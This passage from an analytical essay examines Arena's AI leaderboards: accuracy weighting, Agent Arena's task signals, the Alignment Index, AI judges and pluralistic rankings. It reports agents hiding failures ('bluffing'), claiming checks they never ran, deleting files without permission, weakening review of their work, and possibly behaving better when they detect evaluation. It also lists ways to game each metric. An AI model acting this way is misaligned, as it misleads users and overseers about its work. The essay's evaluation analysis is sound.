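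Only models that are less accurate than their opponents gain from making no claims. B would drop from 0.79 to 0.50 by doing so. But if the least accurate models stopped making claims, the average accuracy of the rest would rise. More of them would then fall below the average and have the same reason to stop, and votes have to prevent that too.

A careful person would often leave out a doubtful claim, so the ranking rewards candour when a model does the same. Adding obvious truths is closer to gaming, because the false claim remains and the reader has more to read. Arena could prevent this by counting false claims instead of averaging, though this would penalise long answers. A developer could also make claims too vague to check. For example, "the bridge opened in the late Victorian period, when many were built" may be uncheckable, unlike "the bridge opened in 1894".

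In the fact-checks, Arena's models made the fewest errors in mathematics and the most on legal and government questions, so a developer that wants to improve accuracy could start with law and government.

Arena's default ranking uses votes without fact-checks. According to Arena's help page, readers can see the accuracy ranking by opening the filters, choosing "Corrections" and selecting "Factuality", but they cannot change the 25% weight given to accuracy. Arena chose that weight so that a model with poor accuracy could not rank high, while voters' preferences would still count for most of the score. A developer can quote whichever ranking suits it.

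Developers have shown no clear sign yet of responding to this ranking. OpenAI's models were already getting more accurate before it existed, so that improvement cannot be a response to it. Better evidence would be accuracy rising faster than the earlier trend in models released since July, especially at companies whose models score lower when accuracy is included.

### Ranking agents by how their tasks turn out

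An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Fact-checking its final message would miss most of what it did. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking based on the tasks users bring to the site's Agent Mode. In one week, users submitted 160,480 tasks, most often writing code (17.5%), looking things up (10.8%) and planning (10.6%).

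Users work with one agent at a time, so they can't compare two answers. The first version of the ranking instead used five signals, one of which involves Bash, a program that runs typed commands.

| Signal | What Arena counts | How an agent could gain without doing better work |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | Present unfinished work as finished |
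| Praise and complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | Sound friendlier |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | Describe a fix convincingly |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent runs after an error before one works, with a penalty for giving up | Follow each error with a harmless command that is sure to work |
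| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Use fewer tools |

The first three signals depend on the user's judgement, and the last two come from the session log. Arena has not said how it sorts messages into praise and complaints, but with about 23,000 tasks a day it almost certainly uses software.

Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so that on average every model gets equally hard tasks and equally patient users. For each signal, a model's score is then

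effect of model j = average result with model j − average result across all models

Arena corrects for how often it draws each model and gives recent sessions more weight. It then averages the effects across the signals and calls the result "net improvement". In the first ranking, Gemini 3 Flash scored −9.2% and Grok 4.3 scored −25.1%.

Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model that completes 20% joins, the average falls to 50%, and the other three each gain 10 points and stay in the same order. A developer therefore cannot reorder its rivals by entering copies of another model, which is sometimes possible under a Bradley-Terry fit. It could still enter copies of its own model to get more chances at a lucky score.

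Agent Arena rewards agents for finishing what people ask for. Users can often see whether an agent has done so, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than to check the date of a bridge. But users don't check everything. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks and admits the failures, and users approve only completed work. Its success rate is 80%. If it hides the failures and users discover only half of them before their last click, its success rate rises to 90%. Arena found agents hiding failures and named the behaviour "Bluffing". It described bluffing as rarer than simply leaving part of a request undone, but more consequential.

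Arena revised the signals on 18 November. Four days later, its *Coding Index* (2026) listed task completion, praise and complaint, steerability and bash reliability, with no column for tool hallucination. It covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting led by 107 points, and the top ten spanned 224 points, compared with 26 in the text ranking. A point may not mean the same on both scales, but a few lucky sessions are unlikely to change the order at the top of the coding ranking.

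The index also shows what each task cost. The median was $33.11 for the leader and $8.60 for second-placed Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort scored 1,190 for $0.22. Arena had added costs in August, along with separate rankings for different kinds of work, because it no longer thought a single performance ranking was enough. It measures costs from real sessions, so an agent that takes needless steps looks more expensive even if its developer charges a low price per word. A developer that can't lead on performance can still stand out by offering the best performance at its price.

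### Scoring conduct

A successful bluff raises an agent's score with users, but the log may show that the work was never done. In October 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. According to IT之家, it looks for three kinds of misconduct:

- *unauthorised action*: the agent does something the user did not ask for;
- *false attribution*: the agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source;
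- *deceptive completion*: the agent claims to have finished work that it has not done.

Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had several models near the top, with Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A later version of Claude Fable led the coding ranking in November, so the agent best at getting code accepted does not necessarily come from the model family with the best conduct.

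Reading 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take one person more than seven years of full-time work, so AI judges probably do most of the labelling. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers similarly used a language model to score records of real coding sessions against a rubric. They first read individual sessions to decide what to look for, and chose *overselling*, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and *monitor evasion*, where it weakens the review of its work. They validated the judge before relying on it.

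Validation is especially important when misconduct is rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bluffs but also flags 1% of honest sessions. A model that bluffs in 1% of sessions would be flagged in about 1.8%, and a model that bluffs in 2% would be flagged in about 2.6%. The second model bluffs twice as often but is flagged less than one and a half times as often, and more than half of the first model's flagged sessions are false alarms.

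Chance also limits the index's precision. If the 90,000 sessions were split equally, each model would have about 3,300. Even with a perfect judge, a measured bluffing rate of 1% would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. The index can therefore distinguish careless models from careful ones, but it can't distinguish between careful models.

A developer can improve its score by training an agent to report plainly which tests it ran and which it skipped, which takes little effort and helps the user. Other ways to raise the score would help the user less. An agent could ask permission before every small step, or run one trivial test so that "the tests pass" is literally true. It could also write "this should work now" instead of making a claim that could be disproved from the log. An agent that does almost nothing will rarely misbehave, like a chatbot that makes no claims. Users would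 dislike such an agent, but their reactions count in other rankings. In November, the menu of agent rankings listed Alignment separately, and none of the coding ranking's four signals measured misconduct directly.

In its October 2026 funding announcement, Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once models detect that they are being tested. Detection is harder in real sessions, because the requests come from people with real work to do. But an agent could learn to recognise the tools that Arena gives it and behave better when it has them than it does elsewhere. Arena could check for this by giving some sessions the tools of another common coding program and comparing the results.

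Arena reported that conduct had improved from one generation of models to the next. As with accuracy, the improvement came before the ranking was public, so developers had other reasons to work on conduct, such as customers not wanting their files deleted.

### Replacing voters with AI judges

Human votes take days to accumulate, but a rank matters most around a model's launch. Since 30 July 2026, Arena has therefore published AutoEval scores, which a reward model trained on past votes can produce in under an hour. Arena labels them as AutoEval and updates them when enough people have voted.

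AutoEval turns the difference between two answers' reward scores into a fractional vote. If one answer scores 1.4 and the other 1.0, the first gets 60% of the vote. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts people's choices 8 to 10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models used as judges, including GPT-5. In tests on more than 40 models, AutoEval always picked the better of two models when their true scores were more than 15 points apart. This helps less at the top of the text ranking, where the first and seventh models were 24 points apart in November and most neighbours were within 5 points of each other.

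AutoEval rewards developers for the same things as votes do, because it learned from votes. If voters overlook errors in confident answers, the reward model won't learn to penalise them. AutoEval also weakens one of Arena's safeguards against memorisation. Prompts in live battles are usually new, but AutoEval reuses prompts that users have already sent, and developers may have kept those their own models received. If a developer had trained on 30% of the prompts, and this had raised its win rate on them from 50% to 60%, its launch score would be about 21 points too high. Arena could largely avoid this by using only prompts that arrived after the developer had finished its model. Human votes would eventually correct the score, but probably after the launch announcement.

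A different weakness of general-purpose models as judges is that they prefer their own answers. Arena found a model choosing its own answers 70% more often than people did. At that rate, a model whose answers people chose in 40% of battles would choose them in 68% as the judge. On Arena's scale, that would turn a 70-point deficit into a lead of about 130 points.

Some of this preference could be justified if the judge recognises good answers that people overlook. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier studies could not settle this because they relied mainly on subjective tasks, which have no correct answer to check against.

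Judges may also choose their own wrong answers simply because the question is too hard for them to recognise a correct answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this by comparing how often a judge wrongly votes for itself with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 questions, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this comparison. Arena's figure comes from comparing judges with people instead, so difficult questions could account for part of it too.

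Style can also sway AI judges. When researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers to change their presentation, the judges changed their choices in 28.6% of cases on average across five features, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when an answer was turned into a comprehensive list. Human voters on Arena gave list items very little weight once length was taken into account. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that developers have more reason to use lists when they expect an AI judge than when they expect human voters.

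These weaknesses also matter for the Alignment Index. If a ranked company's model labels the sessions, it may rate that company's agents too favorably. Arena could have models from several companies label the same sessions and publish how often their labels differ.

### Voters who want different things

Fact-checks and logs help with questions that have a correct answer, but not when one group of users wants brief, formal replies and another wants warm, detailed ones. A Bradley-Terry fit treats all votes as if they came from one average person. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, shows how this can leave a large minority unrepresented.

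In one example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In any pair, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes, so the ordinary ranking is a to f. Someone from the 40% who tries the top three models will find only the three they like least.

Arena can't detect the problem from the votes alone. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population of ten equal groups that produces the same win rate as the first for every pair. In this second population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and the same top three suits them well. To tell the two populations apart, Arena would need to know which votes came from the same person.

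Their remedy is a condition called *local stability*. A top-k list is locally stable if, for each model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. A ranking is stable if this holds for every k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the top three are unstable. Putting f in third place fixes this, because everyone's favourite is then among the first three.

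The proposed method builds such a list in rounds. It first picks a small group of models that represents many users well, then sets those users aside and picks models for the rest. Each user has to make a series of comparisons to show whose favourites are missing.

The guarantee is much weaker than the ideal. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the share of users who prefer an excluded model to every model on a list of k is at most about 16/k, plus an allowance for estimation error. In one of their settings, the total is 19/k. That is 190% for a top ten, which rules out nothing, and 19% for a top hundred. The guarantee for full rankings is somewhat looser. In partly simulated tests based on Arena's data, the method did better than the proof requires, while the ordinary ranking sometimes violated local stability.

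Arena would also need voters who each judge many more battles. In the proof, the number of comparisons per user grows with k/ε², where ε is the allowed error. The 19/k guarantee uses an ε of 0.01, which makes 1/ε² equal to 10,000. The method may need far fewer comparisons in practice, but most visitors judge only a few battles. The proof also assumes that a user choosing between the same two models always prefers the same one. To allow for people whose preferences vary by task, Haghtalab and colleagues treat each combination of person and task as a separate user, but this leaves even fewer comparisons for each.

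If the method worked at this scale, it would reward a developer whose model is the favourite of a group that the leading models serve badly. The specialist coding model that loses out under an average win rate would have a better chance of a high place. A model that everyone considers second best would do worse than it does now. Entering a copy of f would not win its developer another place in the top three, because at most about half of those who like f, or 20% of all users, would happen to prefer the copy, and that is less than a third.

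A small group could also abuse the rule. Under exact local stability, just over 5% of users can secure a place in the top 20 for a model they always prefer, even if everyone else dislikes it. In an ordinary ranking, the same group would raise a model's win rate from 20% to only 24%, still 200 points behind an average opponent. Sincere preferences can cause problems too, because if one user in ten likes to be told they are always right, a stable top ten must include a model that does this.

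### Separate rankings for experts and occupations

A simpler way to serve different users is to publish more rankings. In November 2025, Arena introduced Arena Expert, which ranks models on expert-level prompts, along with categories for different occupations, so a hospital or law firm can look at rankings for requests like its own. Arena recommends the expert ranking for telling leading models apart and has used it to compare models that reason at length before answering with those that don't. Haghtalab and colleagues mention Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a finer version that estimates a separate ranking for each prompt.

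These rankings sort prompts into categories, whereas local stability is about people. If the 60% and the 40% both ask for help with the same contract and differ only in how they like an answer written, their prompts fall into the same category and the majority's taste prevails there too. A hard legal question may also come from a client who cannot tell which answer is right, so Arena would have to verify who is voting to know what lawyers think.

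Expert rankings give developers a reason to work on difficult professional requests, which count for little in the overall score because they are uncommon. But expert rankings also have fewer votes, so luck matters more and developers gain more from submitting extra copies of a model, as Hays and colleagues showed in simulations.

Some developers pay attention to categories. Microsoft AI used category results in a product launch, which shows that it finds them useful for publicity but does not show that it trained its model with them in mind.
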